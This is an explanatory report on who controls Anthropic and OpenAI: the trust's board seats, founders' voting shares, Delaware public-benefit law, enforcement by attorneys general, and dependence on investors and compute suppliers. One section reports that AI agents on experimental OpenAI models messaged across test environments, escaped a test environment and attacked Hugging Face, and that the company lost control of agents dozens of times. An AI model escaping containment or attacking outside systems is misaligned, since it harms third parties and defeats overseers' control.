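Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust gained its seats in stages that depended on dates and on how much money the company had raised. The trust's early choices included Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, who joined the board in 2024. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

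Four directors chosen by the trust served together only briefly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. He joined Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment didn't mention the trust, so loops inferred that the trust had chosen him by working out who had elected everyone else. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not filled the seat by late October. This vacancy was separate from the empty fifth seat among the trustees.

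Anthropic's board had six members and one empty seat in October 2026. The trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital.

If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, the vote would have been tied. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter, so Dario Amodei could have approved the release. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, because he would have had a conflict. The trust could have prevented this kind of tie by filling its empty seat, as loops urged.

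Under earlier versions of the charter, even four directors would sometimes have been too few to approve a decision on their own. For matters listed in an unpublished agreement, Anthropic needed the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or the director elected by the preferred investors. On a full board of seven, the trust's four directors would have made up 57 percent, so they would have needed a fifth vote or the consent of the investors' director. Three directors on a board of five would also have fallen short, at 60 percent. By October 2026 the charter no longer contained the rule, although loops thought that a separate agreement with investors probably still gave their director some powers.

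### The founders' share

Anthropic rewrote its charter again for the November 2026 listing. The company now has five classes of common stock, which separate voting power from ownership. Its Class N shares carry almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry control of the board.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
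| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company belonging to seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Stockholders decide most questions put to them by the general vote, including who fills the three board seats outside the trust's control. A single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of this vote, so the founders would win even if every Class A share were voted against them, and issuing more stock doesn't reduce their majority. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven founders holds about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give most of this stake away, but would keep their voting majority.

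Popular AI lists the seven founders who will control Anthropic: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company still considers Mann a co-founder, although he is not part of the voting group.

A majority of the founders who remain in the group must agree on how to vote the share. If they can't, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. A majority is four people when all seven founders remain, and fewer as founders leave. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days, so at the minimum of three, two people could direct a majority of the general vote.

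When the share lapses, Class A stockholders will decide the general vote, but they will not be able to replace the directors quickly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will then split into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. Companies once used staggered terms like these to slow hostile takeovers. The trust's right to elect a majority has no expiration date, so its relative power should grow as the founders depart.

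### The fourth seat depends partly on the company

While the founders' share lasts, only the trust's four seats prevent the founders from choosing the whole board. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on a TechCrunch article, describes a condition on one of those seats as the board's check on the trust. When the trust nominates this "designated" director, or wants to remove that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

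The trust therefore has a free choice for only three of the seven seats, and its majority depends on the fourth, the designated seat. If the trustees chose a well-known critic of fast AI development for that seat, the committee could object, and the critic would need the employees' support. The trustees might avoid an objection by picking someone the company's leaders already liked. They could still put the critic in one of the other three seats when it came open.

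Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company," in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's voting rights, so Amodei can help judge one of the trust's choices.

The employees' vote gives this director a partial constituency. Employees may notice that a nominee is unqualified or too close to management. But they are a poor substitute for the public. They may worry about safety more than investors do, but many hold much of their savings in Anthropic stock, and a long delay could cost them money. They can also only accept or reject the trust's nominee.

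### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic expected to revise the trust as it gained experience. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as a modest experiment. The trust's designers expected the trustees to agree on most changes with the board or with the other stockholders. As a failsafe, they let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power over the board, since by then the company should have less need to correct the design and more reason to protect it.

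Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the later threshold as 85 percent of the voting power, starting in November 2025. Before that, one route required 75 percent, excluding nonvoting preferred shares and the trust's own stock, and another required majorities among the founders' and preferred stock. A language model checked these entries, so they are less reliable than the agreements. They also describe Anthropic as a private company, before the founders' share existed, so the same percentages may not apply now.

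The listing made founders and employees more important. In September 2026, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees a special class of stock, which became Class E, to break ties on some corporate questions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), based on a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic refers investors to the prospectus's sections on its governance structure and capital stock for the exact voting terms.

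If Mowshowitz is right, the founders can't overrule the trust without the employees' support. Suppose the trust's four directors vote to hold back a model and the other three object. The founders couldn't use their 50.1 percent to dismiss the four, because the general vote doesn't cover directors the trust elects. They would have to persuade the employees to join them in changing the trust. If the employees refused, the delay would stand for as long as the four stayed united.

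#### Critics who think the override makes the trust weak

Before the listing, most criticism focused on investors. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The company had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajorities needed to override the trust, and a few large stockholders such as Amazon and Google might have been able to gather enough votes. Investors would be most tempted to do so in the cases Anthropic created the trust for, when safety was expensive and they wanted the company to go ahead anyway.

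Other readers thought the charter protected the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* interpreted an earlier version to mean that the trust's stock would last until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower the trust before then. Both readings could be correct, because the charter was only one of the relevant documents. Loops also found no override in the September 2026 version and concluded that any override must be in the unpublished trust agreement. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, noted that Anthropic had still not disclosed the trust's terms. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly four days later.

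The worry about Amazon and Google is weaker now. Zinner puts their stakes at 14.6 and 13.4 percent, but both hold Class N stock, which has no general vote. Ordinary investors can't win a general vote against united founders either. The more serious concern now is that the people who can override the trust include the executives whom its directors supervise. These executives may care about the mission more than outside investors do, but they also have careers, reputations and a great deal of money at stake in the company's success.

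An override can also affect who becomes a director even if nobody uses it. Trustees who know that the founders and staff could overrule them may choose directors whom those groups will accept. Outsiders could not distinguish this from trustees choosing the same directors on their own independent judgment.

#### Why the designers wanted an override

If a body chooses its own members and can't be overruled, no one else can correct its mistakes. Suppose the trustees came to believe that Anthropic should stop developing AI, though almost everyone else who cared about its mission thought this would only hand the lead to less careful companies. Or suppose three trustees used their majority to appoint friends as trustees and directors. In either case, the public couldn't remove the trustees, and without an override the company couldn't either.

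Fried and Reiter see the override as an advantage because they worry about directors who are too powerful. Fortune reported in June 2026 that their paper rated Anthropic a better model than OpenAI, largely because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. They reason that people who might have to pay for a misguided decision should have some way to stop it. AI Lab Watch sees the same power as a defect because it fears that cautious directors will give way to people who stand to profit.

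There is a reasonable case for a failsafe, particularly in a new kind of institution, but an override protects the mission only if its holders are more likely to correct the trust's mistakes than to block its sound decisions. Founders and employees understand the technology better than outside shareholders do, so they are better judges of whether a trustee has made a technical mistake, but worse judges of whether their own company is moving too fast.

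## Legal duties that almost nobody can enforce

The public cannot vote out the directors who represent its interests, but a court might still hold them accountable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written duties to the public into their legal documents, and a court can order a company to follow its own charter. However, a court acts only when someone with standing brings a claim, which for most of these duties means investors, the company itself or a state official.

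### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs, so the same short set of rules governs them. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance profit, the interests of the people they affect and a public benefit. It defines a public benefit loosely, as any positive effect on some group other than the stockholders, including an artistic or religious effect.

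The statute sets no weights for the three interests that directors must balance. Fried and Reiter write that directors could count them equally, or give profit 20 percent and the other two 40 percent each. They mean this as a warning to investors, but a board could also give profit 90 percent and say that it had balanced the interests. They found no Delaware court decision that would help a director choose the weights.

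Section 365 requires directors to strike the balance, but this duty is very easy to satisfy. A decision satisfies the duty if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A challenger must therefore prove much more than that the decision was wrong. In the earlier example of the biology model, the director who wanted to release it and the director who wanted to wait would both satisfy the duty if each had studied the test results.

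Owning the company's stock also does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit against the public interest, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director with $100 million of shares can therefore usually vote to speed up a release and still count as disinterested.

Section 365 also rules out claims by the public. Directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. If an AI model damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the company for negligence, but it could not sue the directors for giving its interests too little weight.

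Under section 366, a PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The statute does not require the company to publish the report or to have a third party certify its performance, though a charter may.

### How many shares it takes to sue

Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. At an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is worth $965 billion, that stake is worth $19.3 billion.

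OpenAI is still unlisted. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If that was about 26 percent of the company, OpenAI was worth roughly $770 billion, and plaintiffs would have needed to own about $15 billion of its shares.

To bring a case at a listed PBC, plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company of Anthropic's size, the lower figure is $2 million. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each could sue.

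A charity could therefore buy $2 million of Anthropic stock and sue as an owner. It would still face the ordinary rules for derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The plaintiff must have owned shares at the time of the decision it is challenging, so a charity that bought stock after a dangerous release could not sue over that release. Any damages normally go to the company, and the charity would have to overcome the same test, lenient toward directors, as any other plaintiff.

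The lower threshold does not help people who own no shares, even if the company's model has harmed them. It helps ordinary investors more. A hedge fund with $2 million of stock can now sue Anthropic's board for giving safety too much weight, and a fund that has lost money on a delayed model has a stronger motive to sue than most charities.

Directors who lose such a case will rarely pay anything. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a charter free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal decisions or those made in bad faith. A plaintiff might argue that a director's failure to balance competing interests was in bad faith, but section 365 blocks that argument unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

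OpenAI's charter removes damages in this way. Fried and Reiter note that this leaves even a stockholder who is sure the directors failed with little financial reason to sue. A court could still order the directors to change course, but there would be no damages from which to pay lawyers who work for a share of them.

### A director whose job is to judge the company's public purpose

Many other states have based their laws on the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a template that the nonprofit B Lab promotes. It does not bind Delaware companies, but unlike Delaware's statute, it requires the board of a publicly traded benefit corporation to include a "benefit director" who is independent of management. Each year, this director must give an opinion on whether the company pursued its public purpose and describe any ways the company or its directors fell short.

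| | Delaware PBC | Model act |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the public benefit | At least every two years, to stockholders | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website |
| Director with a special duty to report | None | Required at publicly traded companies, optional at others |
| Who can sue over the public purpose | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million of shares if the company is listed | The company, any director, holders of 2% of a class of shares, holders of 5% of a parent company, and anyone else the charter or bylaws name |
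| Duty to the people who should benefit | None | None |
| Damages | None from directors without a conflict, if the charter removes them | None from the company |

The law itself creates one kind of public-interest director, the benefit director, but shareholders elect this person and can remove them in the usual way. A benefit director who honestly reports that the company neglected its purpose could lose the next election. The model act does protect benefit directors from lawsuits by limiting their personal liability to self-dealing, willful misconduct or knowing violations of the law, whatever the charter provides.

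Under the model act, any director can bring a lawsuit called a "benefit enforcement proceeding," so a benefit director outvoted by the rest of the board could take the dispute to a judge. Delaware's PBC statute gives directors no such right, so an outvoted director would have to find a stockholder with enough shares to sue. The model act also lets a company name a consumer group or a university in its charter and give it the right to sue, but few companies have any reason to do this.

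### OpenAI's mission-only clause

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter replaces the usual balance with a rule that the directors of OpenAI Group "must solely consider the Mission." They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests or anyone else's. Delaware and California required this rule. According to Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, the two states' attorneys general define these issues to include everything that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does.

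The clause mainly works as a defense. Directors who comply with it, or help others comply, do not breach their duties and cannot be liable for doing so. If OpenAI held back a model on safety grounds and a competitor took its customers, OpenAI's investors would have almost no claim against the board. Fried and Reiter expect so many AI projects to raise safety issues that the clause will often allow, or even require, directors to ignore profit.

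It is much less clear who can act when directors disobey the clause. Investors with enough shares might have standing, but few would pay for a lawsuit to make the board ignore investors' financial interests. Most of the people the clause protects own no shares.

OpenAI has also not published its interpretation of "safety and security," an omission that Not For Private Gain criticized in September 2026. If the company cut its spending on monitoring experimental models, the directors could treat the cut as a safety decision, for which they must ignore the savings, or as a budget decision, for which they may consider them.

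### What the attorneys general can do

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, and state attorneys general can enforce charities' legal duties. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Jennings legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has authority because the Foundation operates and holds charitable assets there.

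Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. A year later she and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for 20 commitments, by Not For Private Gain's count. Besides the Foundation's power over board seats and its committee's power over releases, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these terms:

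- OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission.
- It needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, in most cases, create new shares that can vote for directors.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.
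- Some of the Foundation's directors must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties.

The annual report goes further than section 366, which would let OpenAI report every two years and only to its stockholders. By September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not published the first report.

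If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta also kept all his other legal rights and made his consent conditional on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* notes that Jennings likewise reserved the right to go to court. According to Fried and Reiter, the two could apparently intervene if the Foundation appointed directors who acted against the mission, or failed to remove them. Neither official has to own shares to take legal action.

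Both officials can also choose to do nothing. An attorney general handles a whole state's legal business and, as the Hershey case showed, may respond to local voters. The law professor Roberto Tallarita doubts that the two offices have the staff to supervise OpenAI. The agreement lets California hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, not to examine how OpenAI tests its models.

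Outsiders can check only some of the commitments. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain judged that OpenAI had clearly kept five of the 20. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mostly because no public evidence suggested otherwise. It listed three as potentially broken, including the mission-only clause, and gave mixed or undecided verdicts on the remaining four.

One of the undecided commitments was to have a second Foundation director with no seat on the company's board. Christiano's appointment that month fulfilled it, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, called this the bare minimum, because two new directors had joined both boards in July and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now sat on both.

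California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a security failure. That July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The lawsuit, announced in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which the state could also use against a company with no public mission.

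California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

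The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, so his office can evidently staff a major case after a well-known incident. But if the complaint is accurate, even an office with subpoena power and a right to quarterly meetings could not get a full list of incidents from the company. Tallarita's doubt seems better founded for routine supervision, where an official has to notice a problem before it makes the news.

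### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so it has nothing like OpenAI's agreements with the two states. Its purpose trust also has no beneficiaries who could sue. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough percentage of its equity for long enough.

These enforcers have more reason to act on some failures than on others. The company's executives would have good reason to sue if the trustees used their seats to reward friends or tried to shut the company down, but not if the trustees became too timid to appoint anyone who might annoy the executives. A group of stockholders who cared about the mission could sue over such timidity if they qualified, but a member of the public could not, however clear the evidence.

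### Outsiders who went to court anyway

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued OpenAI and its leaders in federal court in 2024. He claimed they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a profit-making business. Few other people could have brought this claim, because it relied on his donations.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The time limit for his claims was three years. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal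 would be difficult.

According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict is not evidence that OpenAI kept its promises. The verdict also does not settle whether a donor who sued in time could win.

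Time limits on lawsuits make gradual change particularly hard to challenge. If a company loosens its commitments a little each year, no single step may seem worth a lawsuit, and by the time the overall change is obvious, the early steps may be too old to challenge. An outsider rich enough to pay for a three-week trial may well be a competitor. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company argued that he had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, but the jurors did not need to consider that argument.

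Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits tried another route on November 12, 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in state court in San Francisco. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, Public Citizen's co-president Robert Weissman had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that control by OpenAI's nonprofit was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board had in fact dismissed Altman two years before the restructuring, although he soon came back.

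Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute that prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse five AI companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models.

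To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The four nonprofits argue that they meet this test because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to one of Aetna's policies. The nonprofits therefore have a plausible claim to standing, but they still have to show that the companies broke the law. A judge may also hesitate to halt most of an industry at the request of four organizations.

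The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's warning to investors that an AI catastrophe might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover, which is their reason for suing before a disaster instead of seeking damages after one.

This argument also applies to companies without a public mission. The plaintiffs sued Google and Meta, which have no public-interest directors, under the same law. Tyler Whitmer, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, co-wrote the Not For Private Gain review that found three commitments OpenAI might have broken. But only OpenAI and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, are parties to the California agreement, so Whitmer presumably cannot sue over a suspected breach, though he can report it to Bonta.

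### Safeguards that respond to the wrong events

Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that Delaware's PBC law would fit OpenAI poorly even if it were stricter. Legislators designed the law for businesses that start out pursuing profit and want to add a public purpose. It protects their directors when they give up some profit for the public's sake.

OpenAI began as a charity. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors who controlled its for-profit arm under the 2019 structure appear to have owed a duty only to the mission. After the arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors could lawfully weigh profit as well. PBC law, which was written to protect directors who depart from the pursuit of profit, now protects OpenAI's directors when they depart from the mission.

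Goldblatt thinks directors' protection from damages has a similar effect, because it covers the decisions that most need policing in a mission-controlled company. The mission is also so broad that, once directors can legitimately pursue profit alongside it, a court has no benchmark for judging how they balanced the two.

The mission-only clause answers part of this criticism, because directors who openly traded safety for revenue could not defend themselves by claiming to have balanced the two. Goldblatt's point is stronger for decisions that nobody labels as safety decisions, such as how fast to hire or which products to build.

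Goldblatt concludes that OpenAI's structure creates "real friction but fires on the wrong triggers." Many of the formal safeguards apply when OpenAI wants to sell itself, amend its charter or release a model. Goldblatt worries more about steady commercial pressure that never triggers these safeguards, government demands that no company can resist, and executives who act without consulting anyone.

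The months before the Hugging Face attack show what a checkpoint can miss. Not For Private Gain recounts that an OpenAI team noticed in May that agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages, but nobody understood what this meant. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test and advised that they did not have to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

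None of these decisions involved a sale, a charter amendment or a release. The Foundation's safety committee could have required changes to the tests at any point, but outsiders do not know whether anyone had told it about the warning signs. The meetings with the attorney general and the annual report happen on a fixed schedule, but a quarterly meeting could easily have come too late to stop an attack that developed over about two months.

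Goldblatt's test case is a confrontation between Anthropic and the Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands at the risk of its business, while OpenAI, which had more elaborate safeguards, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader rather than to its corporate form. A single episode cannot really separate the two, because a company's structure may affect who leads it and how much they dare to risk. Goldblatt still sees some use in structure because it can make a failure visible and damaging enough for others to respond.

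### The case for protecting directors from lawsuits

The rules that keep the public out of court also protect directors who put safety first. Suppose OpenAI's board holds back a model for six months and a competitor wins its customers. Investors might blame the directors for billions of dollars in losses. If directors could be held personally liable for those losses, few people would accept the job, and those who did would have a strong reason to approve the release. The lenient test, the shareholding threshold and the freedom from damages remove most of that risk.

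Giving everyone standing to sue would not necessarily make AI companies more cautious. A patient who wants a medical model sooner is as much a part of humanity as someone who fears it, and could sue over the delay. Competitors could sue too, and the side with more money for lawyers might not be the one that wants more safety tests.

This is a good reason to limit who can sue and over what, but it doesn't justify all of the present protection. If Weiss is right that directors of ordinary companies can already defend caution as good for long-term value, then cautious directors needed little extra protection. The protection also covers careless directors. A board that studies alarming test results and releases the model anyway is nearly as safe from damages as one that waits.

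OpenAI's charter could have given directors who follow the mission more protection than those who neglect it. The mission-only clause would, on its own, protect directors who follow the mission on safety issues. But the charter also has a broader provision that removes damages for most other failures, so a director who neglects the mission has little more to fear from a court than one who honors it. Pressure on directors in either direction has to come from people who can hurt the company without suing it.

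## Dependence on investors, computing power, staff and management

People who supply something a company needs can put pressure on it without suing. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory, according to which organizations tend to do what their most important suppliers want, even if those suppliers have no formal authority. An AI company depends on money, computing power, skilled staff and people who understand its technology, and its public-interest directors usually control none of these.

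According to Pfeffer and Salancik, a supplier's power depends on how badly the organization needs the resource, how freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and how hard the resource would be to find elsewhere. An organization may spend little on a resource it badly needs. A hospital, for example, spends a small part of its budget on electricity but could not stay open without it. The electricity company still has little say in how the hospital treats its patients, because the law usually requires the company to serve every customer who pays.

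Weiss distinguishes between formal and informal control of AI startups. Formal control means legal powers, such as board seats and vetoes. Informal control is the influence that comes from holding the money, computing power or knowledge a startup needs. Weiss argues that giving public-interest directors formal control helps the public only if they also have real influence over decisions and make safer decisions than the company's insiders would.

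Credibility is the one resource these directors can bargain with. If several of them resigned in protest, customers, recruits and officials might stop believing the company's safety promises. But each director can resign only once and loses their vote by doing so.

### Money that arrives in stages

Venture investors usually fund a startup for a year or two, look at the results, and then decide whether to give it more money. An investor who dislikes a board's decision can influence it without a vote, because the directors know that the company will soon be asking for money again.

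In 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The restructuring would end the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit's directors had the legal power to refuse, and no shareholder could outvote them. But a director who wanted to keep the cap had to weigh it against the possible loss of $20 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue for the year.

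OpenAI completed the restructuring two months before SoftBank's deadline. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, but the nonprofit kept its power over the board. OpenAI needed the investors' money, but it also needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept the deal, because they could have gone to court to block it.

Weiss doubts that profit caps do much to restrain the largest investors. Big technology companies often invest in AI startups to sell them services or to get early access to new technology, and a cap on returns doesn't limit those benefits.

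Staged funding can continue after a company has grown very large. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock and offered up to $20 billion more through 2030. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that some of this money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and that Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses a target. Anthropic says it has exceeded every target so far.

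A director who wanted a six-month delay for the model discussed earlier, which might help an amateur make a pathogen, would have to ask whether the lost sales could push Anthropic below one of Google's targets. This would be true even if Google did not know about the model or had no view on it. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes that investors test whether the people with authority to pause a release would still have it after a missed revenue target.

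### Computing power from companies that also own shares

Training and running large AI models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, and only a few companies can supply them on this scale. Sam Altman told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed." *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which quotes the remark, adds that a substantial part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI probably took the form of credits for Microsoft's own cloud computing services.

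Anthropic's prospectus describes this kind of dependence in much more detail. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company has promised to pay $900.9 billion over about two decades, mostly for computing. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

The first year's bills average about $17.7 billion a quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $17 billion, and the company made an operating loss. Revenue was still growing fast, so Anthropic may well be able to pay, but only if it keeps growing.

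*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the latest minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The table combines these figures with Zinner's account of the contracts and of the suppliers' other interests in Anthropic.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | How Anthropic can leave | Supplier's other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix | 13.4% of the stock; up to $10 billion more in financing |
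| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix | 14.6% of the stock; up to $15 billion more in financing |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | After an unfixed serious breach, or in part if Microsoft never delivers some capacity | Owns stock and buys Anthropic's models |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in early 2027 | Develops competing models |

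Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing power. Its own customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

The contract with SpaceX is more flexible, but SpaceX can also cancel it on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expects to be buying about $3.1 billion of capacity a month from SpaceX, and would have about three months to replace it if SpaceX wanted the chips for its own models.

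Some suppliers also lend Anthropic the money to pay them. Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, leases equipment to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an arrangement that lets Anthropic borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom for the rent. The 9 percent interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so any amount borrowed doubles in about eight years.

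According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion owed by a separate entity that bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom could lose a great deal if Anthropic's revenue fell, so it has a strong interest in Anthropic's decisions, though it has no vote on them.

The suppliers' purchase of $26 billion of nonvoting stock in November 2026 added to ties like these. Zinner explains that $12.5 billion of the money from Google and AMD counted toward financing they had already offered conditionally. Anthropic now has that money regardless of its revenue or chip deliveries.

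None of this proves that suppliers tell Anthropic what to do. Zinner notes that the contracts give suppliers rights, but that this doesn't show anyone has used those rights as pressure. Anthropic also buys from several suppliers, which by Pfeffer and Salancik's reasoning should weaken each supplier's influence. The fixed bills may matter more than any individual supplier's threats. A director who knows that $70.7 billion is due within a year can see the danger of delaying a profitable model without any pressure from Google.

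A supplier could also push an AI company toward caution. Schwartz, Palazzolo and colleagues reported in *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* that Amazon's chief executive voiced concerns about one of Anthropic's models before the federal government acted against it. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no general vote, but its chief executive can be heard in Washington without one.

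### Employees as "superstakeholders"

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against the wrong people. Both companies limited the power of ordinary shareholders to push for profit, but gave stock, or similar claims on future profits, to employees and suppliers they could not easily replace. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they have a shareholder's interest in profit and can also damage the company by leaving.

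The argument assumes that stock gives employees a reason to favor bolder decisions. An engineer who earns only a salary gains little if a risky product succeeds and may lose a job if it fails, so has reason to prefer a stable company. An engineer with a large stock grant could become a millionaire if the product succeeds. Skilled AI developers can also find new jobs quickly, which makes failure less frightening.

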